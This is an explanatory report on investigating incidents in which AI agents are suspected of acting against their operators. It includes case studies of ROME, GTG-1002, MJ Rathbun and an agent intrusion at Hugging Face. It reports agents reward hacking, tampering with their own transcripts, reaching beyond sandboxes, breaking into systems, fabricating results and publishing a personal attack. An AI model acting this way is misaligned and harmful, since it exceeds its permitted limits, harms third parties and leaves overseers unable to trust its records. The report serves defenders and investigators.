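# Incident response when an AI system is suspected of acting against its operators' instructions

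## What incident response is, and what changes when the suspect is an AI system

Incident response means detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from a harmful event in computer systems. Banks, hospitals, governments and software companies do it routinely, and the suspects are nearly always people, such as criminals after money, spies or employees with a grudge. Now the suspect can also be an AI agent, which is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that let it take actions as well as write text. An agent's operator is the company or person that runs it and sets its limits. The agent may delete, copy or break into something its operator never asked it to touch. Somebody then has to find out what happened, stop the activity, preserve the evidence and tell those affected.

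The subject became urgent in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in by an unknown automated attacker. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attacker was its own models, which it had been testing. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* covers both disclosures. A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear, agreed thresholds at which an AI system escaping human oversight should trigger an emergency response.

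### The phases of a response

The usual American reference on incident response is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi et al., 2025), published as SP 800-61 Revision 3 by NIST, the US government's standards institute. It replaced a 2012 handbook that described the work as a cycle of preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and a review that informed the next round of preparation. In 2012 a team could usually finish handling an incident in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new version recommends that teams pass on lessons as they learn them. It groups the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself.

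The older names for the phases are still useful. In preparation, an organisation makes backups, sets its systems to keep logs, and writes down who may disconnect or shut down which systems. Detection starts with monitoring, which turns up far more odd events than incidents. Staff check each suspicious event against written criteria and declare an incident if it meets them. Some reports come from outside, and Nelson and colleagues ask organisations to take it seriously when a stranger complains that the organisation's machines are attacking his. In analysis, the team works out the order of events, the machines involved, the root cause and the extent. Nelson and colleagues warn that an incident can continue unnoticed if the team searches only superficially for other targets.

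Containment stops the incident from spreading. The team then removes whatever the intruder left behind, such as new accounts, and restores systems from backups it has checked. Finally, it writes a report on what happened and how well the response worked.

NIST uses a definition of an incident from a 2014 US statute. It covers anything that endangers information or computer systems without lawful authority, and any breach of an organisation's security or acceptable-use policies. The definition doesn't require a human culprit, so it includes an AI agent that copies files against its instructions. But every example that Nelson and colleagues list involves an attacker, and a team that has practised only on such examples will start by looking for an intruder.

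### How AI companies train and test agents

A model first learns from a large amount of text. Its developer then usually trains it further through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A cheat that yields the right result can score as well as honest work. In one case from the technical report that OpenAI published on its incident in August 2026, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it, submitted the copy and earned the reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. It matters to an investigator because an act that looks like a sudden lapse may be a habit that training reinforced.

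An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, and companies often run one on many copies of the model at once. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's internal runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it in July 2026, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and how they behave.

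Each copy works in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems and the open internet. The isolation is rarely complete. An agent that writes software has to fetch software packages, and some tasks require a browser, so OpenAI let its sandboxes reach an internal package store and, for certain jobs, the web through a controlled route. The limits varied by job.

The developer also switches off some safeguards when testing for dangerous skills, because the screening programs that block hazardous requests and answers in public use would hide what the model can do. The SANS Internet Storm Center makes the fair point that such a test measures the upper limit of a model's ability and tells us little about how a public product behaves. That is less reassuring to a response team, which has to deal with very capable models where they run with the fewest restraints.

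### Three questions of attribution

Attribution means establishing who or what caused an act. For an agent, three questions cover most of it:

1. Which account or process acted?
2. Was a person directing it at the time?
3. Had the instructions or the set-up allowed the act?

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that sorts invoices overnight and has its own key to the file store. At 3 a.m., somebody or something uses that key to copy 4,000 customer files to an outside address, and an alarm goes off.

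The file store's access log partly answers the first question. It shows which key opened the store, when, for which files and from what network address. To find out whether the agent used the key, investigators compare the log with the list of running jobs and with the agent's transcript, the stored record of its instructions, actions and tool results. If the agent was running on the machine that sent the request and its transcript shows a copy command at the same second, that is good evidence that the agent used the key. If the request came from a machine where no agent was running, a thief probably has the key. This comparison is less useful when a key is shared, because investigators can't tell from the access log which holder used it. OpenAI, for example, had by design given many of its research jobs one credential for the package store.

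Login and operator records help answer the second question because they show who launched the run, who was connected at 3 a.m., and whether anyone sent the agent a message partway through. A message from an employee at 2:58 would be a strong lead. An empty login record doesn't rule out human involvement, because a person can steer an agent without logging in, for example by hiding instructions in an invoice that the agent will read. Security staff call this prompt injection, and any trace of it should be in the transcript, among the material the agent read.

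To settle the third question, investigators read the prompts (the written instructions), the settings that gave the agent its access, and the transcript. If the prompt told the agent to keep spare copies of everything wherever there was room, the agent was following a foolish instruction. If the prompt forbade moving customer files, the copying was an unsanctioned action. The case is harder if the prompt didn't mention customer files and the key happened to open the whole store. The set-up then made the copying possible, but whether it authorised the copying is a matter of judgement, and the operator and the customers may well disagree. In an evaluation, the answer depends on the agreed scope of the test. Permission to attack a practice target inside the sandbox doesn't cover attacking a company outside it.

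The transcript may also hold the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. A line about a nearly full disk would be useful evidence of a motive, but it would not prove that the motive caused the act.

The company's next step depends on the answers. If someone stole a key, the company replaces it and looks for the thief. If an employee was steering the agent, human resources and perhaps the police get involved. If the prompt was bad, the company rewrites it. The company has an AI system acting against instructions only if the agent itself ran the command, with nobody steering it and nothing allowing it. In that case, the company has to worry about every other copy of the same model.

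All this depends on records kept from before the incident. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) lists the minimum: prompts, outputs, tool calls, searches of stored documents, and the identity of the user or system behind each. Where several agents work together, their separate entries need a common identifier so that investigators can follow the chain from one to the next. The paper, written by consultants at Deloitte, is mostly about assistants that an outsider has hijacked, but the list is just as useful when there is no outsider. It also notes that prompts routinely contain personal data, so a company needs strict access controls on the logs and limits on how long it keeps them. Investigators can't rely on logs that the company can't legally retain.

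According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to go further and establish which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Because a full inquiry could take weeks or months, as METR acknowledges, a response team has to act on much less information.

### What differs from an ordinary intrusion

A company investigating an ordinary break-in can see only its own side, not the attacker's machines, orders or motives. An operator investigating its own agent has nearly everything, including the instructions, the model, the transcripts and the power to stop the runs. A victim of somebody else's agent has none of these, as in an ordinary break-in. The drawback for the operator is that it is also investigating its own product and its own staff's decisions. The SANS Internet Storm Center advised reading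 OpenAI's first account sceptically for a related reason: a story about a dangerously capable model can also serve as marketing.

The suspect also exists in many copies. Ending one run leaves the others going, and because the copies share the same weights, several may independently take the same forbidden step. After tracing a step to the agent, investigators still need to find out whether one run took it once or the model takes it whenever the task is hard enough.

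METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought, a record of reasoning that human suspects rarely leave. Each transcript was extremely long, so METR's three investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Some of their findings therefore rely on the agents' reading of the transcripts rather than their own.

METR found that agents had altered the recorded actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The alterations it saw were small tests, but it could not rule out larger ones that it had missed. OpenAI wrote that no tampering attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements seem to conflict, though they may concern different runs or different logs. A transcript is safer evidence when it agrees with a second record made on a machine the agent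 could not reach.

### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

Every response team must choose between recovering quickly and watching the intruder for longer. Nelson and colleagues describe teams that divert an attacker into a sandbox to gather evidence. They advise teams to talk to the legal department first, because the attacker may use the delay to reach other systems.

Shutting down an agent carelessly can also destroy evidence. Sandboxes are often temporary, and a run's working files may vanish when the run ends. In the runs that METR studied, even resetting the sandbox wiped recent history from the transcript. Investigators can't simply rerun the agent to see what happened, because the same prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, as Meghnagi and colleagues point out. They mostly have to reconstruct events from logs.

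If an agent is still inside its operator's systems, administrators should first cut its network access and revoke its keys, which stops most of the harm. They should then copy its files, transcript, prompts and settings before ending the run. OpenAI did something similar on 5 July 2026, when it took a compromised package store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Responders should also log their own actions so that a later reader can tell their deletions from the agent's. Formal custody records, which show a court who has handled the evidence, are not standard in every incident, but they seem worthwhile here because nobody knows at first whether a person is behind the act.

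The model is evidence too. A company that deletes the checkpoint, the saved copy of the weights, can no longer test whether the model would do the same again. Locking the checkpoint away also limits what investigators can learn. METR could not question the model most involved in the July events, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

This order of work fails if the agent already has a foothold in somebody else's systems, because speed then matters more than a complete record. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

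### Who decides what

Meghnagi and colleagues write that at least four parties inside a company share responsibility for any AI incident: the security team, the team that runs the AI platform, the owner of the application, and the privacy or legal office. They warn that if nobody has decided who does what, no one responds. The cases involve more parties than these four.

- Administrators, including on-call security staff, can revoke keys, isolate machines and end runs, as far as company policy authorises them.
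- Safety researchers judge whether the behaviour was an accident of one run or a tendency of the model. At OpenAI a group of safety leaders makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.
- Executives take the expensive decisions, such as closing a critical service, pausing training or going public.
- Lawyers advise on whom the company must notify and may bring in outside experts themselves, which can affect legal privilege, the protection that keeps some communications and work out of court.
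- Outside forensic firms decide which of the company's findings they will confirm; they can act on its systems only as far as their contract permits. OpenAI used the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of events.
- Regulators can demand notice and open inquiries under the laws they enforce.
- Police decide whether to open a criminal investigation. NIST's guidance has organisations contact them through designated people, on criteria written in advance and with management's approval.

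## Person or system? Three earlier cases

In the invoice agent example, one company held every record it needed. Real investigators have had less evidence, and in three earlier cases either the first suspicion or the public account was in doubt. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had nearly all the evidence in its own systems but first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, could see only the part of a hacking campaign that ran through its own product. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a free software library, had little evidence beyond public web pages.

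### ROME: alarms from the training servers

ROME is a coding agent that a team at Alibaba trained partly by reinforcement learning. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), briefly describes the incident. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations coming from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal network resources. Others looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which a computer performs calculations to earn digital coins. The team had seen no sign of trouble in its training statistics.

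The team first treated the alarms as an ordinary security incident, caused by either wrongly set outbound network rules or an outside break-in. This was reasonable, since criminals often break into powerful servers to mine cryptocurrency. But the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system records and the traces of the training episodes (an episode is one attempt by the agent at one task). The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In the model's logs, the team found the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

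Some steps in the argument that the model was responsible are stronger than others. A wrong firewall rule can let traffic out, but some program still has to send it, so a misconfiguration can't be the full explanation. An intruder could have sent the traffic, but would have little reason to be active only during certain episodes. An intruder mining cryptocurrency would most want the processors when the agent was leaving them idle.

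The match in time is stronger evidence when fewer agents were running. Suppose a single agent executes code for a tenth of the day. If twenty separate alarms had nothing to do with the agent, the chance that all of them would fall within that tenth is one in 10<sup>20</sup>. (A burst of alarms from a single connection counts as one alarm.) Now suppose a thousand agents run side by side, each executing code for a tenth of the time. On average, a hundred are executing code at any moment, so every alarm coincides with some episode, and the match is useless unless investigators know which sandbox sent the traffic. This matters for ROME because the team built its sandbox system to run tens of thousands of environments at once. The system also has a component that controls the sandboxes' outbound connections, so records that tie traffic to a sandbox may well exist. The team mentions "specific episodes",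 which suggests that it could tell them apart, but it doesn't explain how.

The logs are therefore the main evidence, as they were for the invoice agent. The firewall provides a second record that, as far as anyone knows, the agent couldn't alter.

Even so, some other explanations would produce the same match. The team built many of its training tasks from outside code, drawing on more than 20,000 public repositories. If one of the packages those projects install had contained a hidden mining program, it would have started when the agent built or tested the project and stopped when the sandbox closed. The alarms would have fallen within episodes of code execution, and the logs would have shown the agent starting the step that led to the traffic, although the agent had done nothing worse than install a package. Instructions hidden in a repository could have had a similar effect, and so could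 an employee who planted a miner in a sandbox.

The team rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the task prompts had asked for the behaviour, and adds that the tasks didn't require it. It is unclear whether the team also ruled out the others. The team knew outside code could be dangerous, because it later planted malicious files and vulnerable packages in practice repositories to teach the model to handle them safely.

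In the most striking episode, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which would let someone at that address get back in past the firewall. Such a connection needs a machine at the other end, and mining normally needs an account to receive the coins. If one person owned both, that person would become the main suspect, but the team's reading would be much stronger if the address belonged to nobody connected to the affair. In describing the incident, the team doesn't identify the owner of the address or mention a mining account, and an outside investigator would want to ask about both first.

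Outsiders also don't have the dates, the number of alarms, the number of runs or the logs. The team doesn't say whether it stopped the training, cut the servers' network access or told anyone outside. It does say that it later pooled its logs, sorted the unsafe behaviour into three categories and built training examples in which the agent acts safely.

On balance, the model is still the most likely cause. The team had the logs, and it had little to gain by admitting that traffic had escaped the sandbox, since it advertises the sandbox's network controls in the same report. It is much less clear why the model did it. The team calls the behaviour a side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning but doesn't show how mining could have earned the agent a reward.

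Later accounts attributed a motive to the AI. In *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, a briefing from the law firm Allens, Bloch writes that the AI determined that more computing power would help it do its job better, and went and got it. The team's account contains no such finding. The motive also fits the facts poorly, because mining uses computing power, and the team complained that mining took capacity away from training.

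### GTG-1002: how much of the work did the AI do?

Everyone agrees that people were involved in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, but how much they did is disputed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company detected the operation in mid-September and linked it to a group that it labelled GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities.

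People chose the targets and deceived Claude by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and to be carrying out defensive tests. They also broke the attack into small technical jobs that each looked harmless. Claude then worked largely unattended, and people returned to approve the important steps: the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper, and the choice of data to take. In one of two examples Anthropic gives with times, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

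Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently, based on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak, the group's system sent thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several per second. Anthropic concludes that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which Anthropic reads as a sign that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining them to a human.

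The request rate shows that nobody was typing the commands one by one. It doesn't show how much the AI decided for itself, since an ordinary script can also send several requests a second. Turning the rate into a percentage also requires a unit, which Anthropic doesn't define. Measured by requests, the AI's share must be close to 100 percent. Measured by working time, the person's share in Anthropic's two examples is between 1 and 14 percent. Measured by the most important decisions, people's share is large. Anthropic's figures for the human share (10 to 20 percent) and the AI's share (80 to 90 percent) add up to 100 percent but measure different things. The first is a share of "total effort", while the second is a share of tactical work only, and Anthropic describes the human role as strategic.

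Another reason to treat the human share as a minimum is that Anthropic, as it acknowledges, can see only what people do with Claude. Its records don't include any planning the group did in meetings, or any work the group did by hand or with another company's model. Anthropic also believes that the group passed its access on to other teams after the first intrusions, and the figure doesn't include those teams' work.

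Security researchers rightly objected to the lack of evidence. The report names no victims and contains no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other defenders could use to search their own logs for the same intruder. Outsiders can't use it to confirm that the break-ins happened or that one group was behind them all, and Anthropic doesn't explain why it links the group to the Chinese state. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, and it ends the report by arguing that the abilities the attackers used make Claude crucial for defence.

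Some of this secrecy is defensible. Victims of espionage rarely want publicity, and Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. The group relied mostly on common open-source tools, so file fingerprints might not have helped other defenders much, though network addresses would still have been useful. The report also discloses flaws in Claude's work that a pure advertisement would have left out. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, claiming credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

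Responders also have to check Claude's output. Claude kept running notes on the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and the data it had taken. A victim who recovered those notes would have a very full record of the attack, but some of it would be made up. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case, and the company doesn't explain how they checked its work.

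The group was Claude's operator, and Claude did broadly what the group wanted. It broke its developer's rules rather than its operator's instructions, and that calls for a different response. Anthropic closed the accounts, improved its detection systems and kept offering its models. If Claude had chosen the targets itself, banning a few customers would have been far from enough.

### MJ Rathbun: an agent with an anonymous owner

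Shambaugh had much less to work with than either company. He helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, proposed a small change to speed up matplotlib. Willison (2026), a blogger who covered the case that week, thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the account's profile. The emoji were a hint that the account ran on OpenClaw, software that lets private individuals run their own agents.

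Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires a person behind new code and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked him personally.

To help establish whether anybody was telling the agent what to do, Shambaugh asked readers of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* for help with the timing of the account's activity, and one of them showed him how to extract it. The agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack had appeared eight hours into that period. No one person keeps up such a rhythm, and the posts had followed one another too quickly for somebody to have researched and written them by hand.

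This is good evidence that a program was running but much weaker evidence that it was acting on its own, because an agent can receive an order at any point in a 59-hour run. Shambaugh acknowledged that he couldn't tell whether the owner had directed the attack. He also sorted the activity by time of day, which can sometimes reveal where a person lives. This didn't help, because the agent was often answering other people, and the results mostly reflected when American users were awake.

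Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* argued the opposite, that the available evidence suggested a person was directing the agent. A reader commenting on *Malicious AI* (2026), a short post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, made the better point that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. Only the owner could have supplied the full instructions.

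The agent's own account was of doubtful help. In a GitHub comment, it wrote that after the attack it had received guidance not to waste effort arguing with maintainers. In the same comment, it named itself as its own deployer. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight. The comment illustrates why AI Investigations, an open reference site for people who investigate AI incidents, advises treating an agent's statements about itself as artifacts rather than testimony.

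Ars Technica, a technology news site, added to the confusion by publishing an article with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site then withdrew the article. An investigator who relied on press coverage could have ended up with statements falsely attributed to the victim as well as false statements from the agent.

Shambaugh also asked anyone who claimed to own the agent to prove it by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a sound way to show control of an account, but it doesn't show what the claimant had told the agent to do.

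#### What the owner said

Six days after the attack, someone came forward anonymously as the agent's owner. According to the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the owner had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the owner switched between models from several companies so that none of them had the full picture. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. The owner said most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". After the complaints began, the owner told the agent to "act more professional".

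In the most important sentence of the statement, the owner wrote, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The owner presumably meant "did not", since the clauses on either side are denials. But having to guess is awkward, because the whole dispute is about instructions.

The owner also released SOUL.md, the plain-text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", along with instructions to have strong opinions and not to be nasty. The owner couldn't say when "Don't stand down" was added. The agent may have written the line itself, because the standard version of the file includes an instruction for the agent to update it. A dated history of the file would probably have settled this in minutes, and Shambaugh had asked for one before the owner appeared.

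He then gave odds, and set out his evidence for each possibility.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without direction | 75% | The 59-hour run; the speed of the posts; the attack stayed online even after the agent had apologised, as if nobody was minding it |
| The owner ordered or approved the post | 20% | The owner could message the agent at any time, could publish on its blog, waited six days and may have invented the file |
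| A person wrote it, posing as an AI or using a chatbot by hand | 5% | No attack of this type had happened before; people often pose as bots |

Under the last heading, Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study of Moltbook, a site where AI agents post, which estimated that 54 percent of the activity came from people posing as bots. The odds are Shambaugh's own judgement, and he was the victim, but they are more careful than most of the coverage. He also noticed a small but rather good clue in the owner's statement, which contains spelling mistakes and the curly apostrophes that word processors insert, while the agent's posts use straight ones. That suggests the statement and the posts came from different writers, but it doesn't establish who ordered the attack.

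#### Why the statement doesn't settle it

An owner who blames the agent is also a suspect, and the agent can't give reliable evidence in reply. The obvious motive for lying is to escape blame, but an owner might also lie to take credit, because an agent that picks a fight without help is a far more interesting experiment than a person who uses a chatbot to insult a stranger. Within two hours of the story spreading on a popular programmers' forum, somebody had created a cryptocurrency named after the agent. Shambaugh suspects opportunists with no link to the owner, but the coin shows that people could make money from the agent's fame.

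An owner with either motive would claim that the agent acted alone, and so would an honest owner, so the claim should barely change anyone's estimate of whether it is true. Admissions that reflect badly on the owner, such as the minimal supervision and the embarrassing personality file, deserve more weight. Even these are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone who had ordered the harassment would gladly admit to carelessness instead.

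Better evidence probably existed elsewhere. The companies whose models the owner used would have received the agent's prompts, and the owner couldn't have edited their copies. Switching between companies would have scattered that record without destroying it. GitHub might also have had login data that pointed to the owner. Shambaugh couldn't compel any of these companies to hand over their records, but a court order might have obtained much of this evidence if it came before the companies deleted their logs. AI Investigations, which files the case as "attribution blocked", therefore seems to go too far in calling attribution here structurally impossible.

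He also could not stop the agent, which was still proposing code changes to other projects days after the attack. He asked the owner to shut it down and asked GitHub to leave the account in place as a public record. By the time he described these requests, the account had become inactive.

Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy hardly matters to the public, since personal attacks now take little effort to produce either way. That is fair from a victim's point of view, but a responder still needs to know whether the owner ordered the attack. If so, there is one harasser to find. Otherwise, other people may be running agents with equally boastful personality files and have no idea what those agents might publish next.

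### The three questions applied

The permission question is the most awkward of the three because the answer depends on whose instructions count. GTG-1002's agent had its operator's permission but not its developer's. MJ Rathbun's owner is not known to have told the agent to attack anyone, but had let it publish without review.

| | ROME | GTG-1002 | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which account or process acted? | Code that ran during particular training episodes | Claude Code, through accounts that Anthropic later banned | Almost certainly an OpenClaw agent using the crabby-rathbun account |
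| Was a person directing it? | Probably not, but outsiders can't exclude planted code | Yes; people chose the targets and approved the main steps | Unknown |
| Had the instructions or set-up allowed the act? | The prompts hadn't asked for it; the set-up let at least one connection out | The operator's instructions did; Anthropic's rules did not | No known order; the personality file encouraged defiance |
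| Record that decided the matter | Firewall times matched with the model's logs | Anthropic's records of how the group used Claude | None |
| Record still missing | The owner of the outside address; the published logs | Indicators that others can check; the people's work outside Claude | The owner's messages to the agent; the dated history of SOUL.md |

Other parties held several of the missing records. The provider of the machine ROME connected to may have known who rented it. GTG-1002's victims had their own logs, and the companies that supplied MJ Rathbun's models may have kept its prompts. An investigator who can't get such records can reach only a probable conclusion.

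## Hugging Face, July 2026: investigating an intruder whose owner was unknown

Hugging Face had far more evidence than Shambaugh, because the intruder had spent days on machines the company could examine. Like him, though, it did not know at first who was running the agent, and it still did not know when it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The much longer *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July. By then OpenAI had come forward, and it contributed to the second account, according to Forlini's Fortune article, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

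The intruder got in on Saturday 11 July through the system that processes datasets that users upload. Over the weekend it collected credentials, spread to several groups of internal machines and gained administrator rights on some of them. OpenAI later reported that its agents had run commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. The activity stopped on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

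### Detection

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security records and pick out real warnings from daily noise. Hugging Face writes that it noticed the break-in when the system connected several warnings, none of which had revealed the intruder on its own.

Rob T. Lee writes in an article for SANS, a training institute, that the intruder's scouting showed up as low-confidence probes, each too minor to pass on to a person. Lee helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Hugging Face's own team reviewed. Suppose a company scores each odd event out of ten and wakes someone up at seven. A hundred events that score two will wake nobody unless the system links them and adds up their scores. Linking them is harder when an intruder works from many temporary machines, because related probes can seem to come from unrelated places.

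The weekend probably delayed detection. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It didn't give the exact time, but if its week starts on Monday, the intruder was undisturbed all Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face also announced that, as one of its repairs, serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so they probably didn't before.

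There may have been a much earlier warning too. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found signs that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers from 13 May, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in September (*OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*). He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the files were tests for weak points, though they saw no sign that the tests had led to a breach. Wiedermann-Moeller blamed OpenAI for missing this activity. Hugging Face, which had received the files, did not respond to Reuters. A few strange files from ordinary accounts are easy to overlook, since strangers upload files to Hugging Face all day.

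### Reconstructing the intrusion

Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, shows 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The clusters average fewer than three actions each, so the investigators had to piece together many small steps.

The actions start two days before the intruder entered Hugging Face. Daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July, more than a quarter of the total. Hugging Face's own logs could not have recorded most of these if they happened elsewhere. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, Hugging Face combined its logs with the agent's own logs, which it recovered from an outside machine the agent had used as a base. The machine belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and the customer had left it open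 to the internet.

Hugging Face probably had these outside logs early. By 16 July, it had counted more than 17,000 recorded events. If it counted events the same way it later counted actions, only about 12,700 of them, the total for 11 to 13 July, could have come from its own systems. This matters for attribution because the agent's logs show what sort of intruder it was much better than a list of failed logins does.

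The team ran AI analysis agents over the log to work out the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It doesn't explain in the disclosure how people checked the results, which matters because METR later had trouble with similar agents.

The evidence was also unusually messy. Lee describes a log full of agents' monologues and fragments of test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence on a machine. The agents seem to have left this misleading evidence unintentionally, whereas an ordinary attacker may plant false evidence as part of a plan that investigators can try to work out.

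The number of actions is a poor measure of harm in such a case. Forlini reports, citing the later account, that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote that account, told her that the agent had made every destructive request to the cloud services with a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out. An investigator who saw only the command names might have concluded that the intruder was trying to do damage.

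The intruder did some harm to customers, though it was limited. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the finding that the intruder had accessed customer content in five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym. It had also read operational records tied to customers' search queries. Lee's summary that "no user data was taken" is therefore too generous, at least if user data includes datasets that users upload.

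Outsiders can check a small part of the reconstruction. A team that monitors public repositories for threats, and described its findings in SC Media, had noticed two that the agent was using to store its working files. The team listed 544 files and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen data. The uploads cover only eight hours and 36 minutes, starting on the afternoon of 11 July, but they include the period when the intruder was gaining wider access. The team made its copies independently of the victim and the agents' operator, so they are a useful check on both parties' accounts.

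### Why the company called the intruder autonomous

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end". Hugging Face thought the system was built on software for security research but did not know which model powered it. It thought the model might be either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run). The attack actually came from a company testing its own models with their safeguards reduced.

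Hugging Face called the agent "autonomous" without ruling out that someone was behind it. On 20 July, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that his team had probably caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him but also paraphrases the company as saying that no human had initiated the attack. Delangue's version is more careful, because even if the logs suggested that nobody was steering the agent from hour to hour, they could hardly show that nobody had launched it.

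The individual signs vary a good deal in strength.

| Sign | What investigators found | Could a person using ordinary automation produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 7,677 actions on 11 July, or one every 11 seconds on average | Yes; a simple script can be much faster |
| Volume | About 17,600 actions, most of them failures | Yes; scanning programs also try thousands of things that fail |
| Short-lived environments | Many temporary sandboxes, and a control channel that moved between public services | Yes; a script can create and delete rented machines |
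| Style of work | New approaches after earlier ones failed | A skilled person could, but would struggle to keep up the pace for days |
| Traces in the logs | Monologues, invented evidence and repeated work | Hardly, unless somebody planted them to mislead |

Speed, volume and temporary machines are therefore weak evidence by themselves, although Hugging Face stressed them in its first disclosure. The request rate in the GTG-1002 case had the same weakness. The way the intruder worked is more informative. Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* contrasts the agent with traditional malware, which usually follows fixed instructions, whereas the agent seemed to decide what to do as it went along. A person can also do that, but more slowly, so the combination of speed and adaptation points to an AI model.

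The files in the public repositories fit this reading. They included four different systems for controlling captured machines, all produced in less than nine hours of work. One careful intruder would build a single system and reuse it. Several copies of a model working in parallel might well duplicate work like this, but so might a badly organised group of people.

None of this rules out a person who checked in occasionally, as people did in the GTG-1002 case, and a victim could easily miss such involvement when reading its own logs. The daily totals don't settle the question either. Activity fell to 1,135 actions on 10 July and rose nearly sevenfold the next day, and an investigator might have interpreted the lull as a person pausing to choose a target.

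Hugging Face's conclusion turned out to be right, but on 16 July the company stated it with more confidence than its published evidence justified. Its later account was better supported. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the company acknowledged there that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses. The Cloud Security Alliance calls the case the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack, which is also doubtful because the security company Sysdig had reported what it called a fully autonomous ransomware attack earlier the same month.

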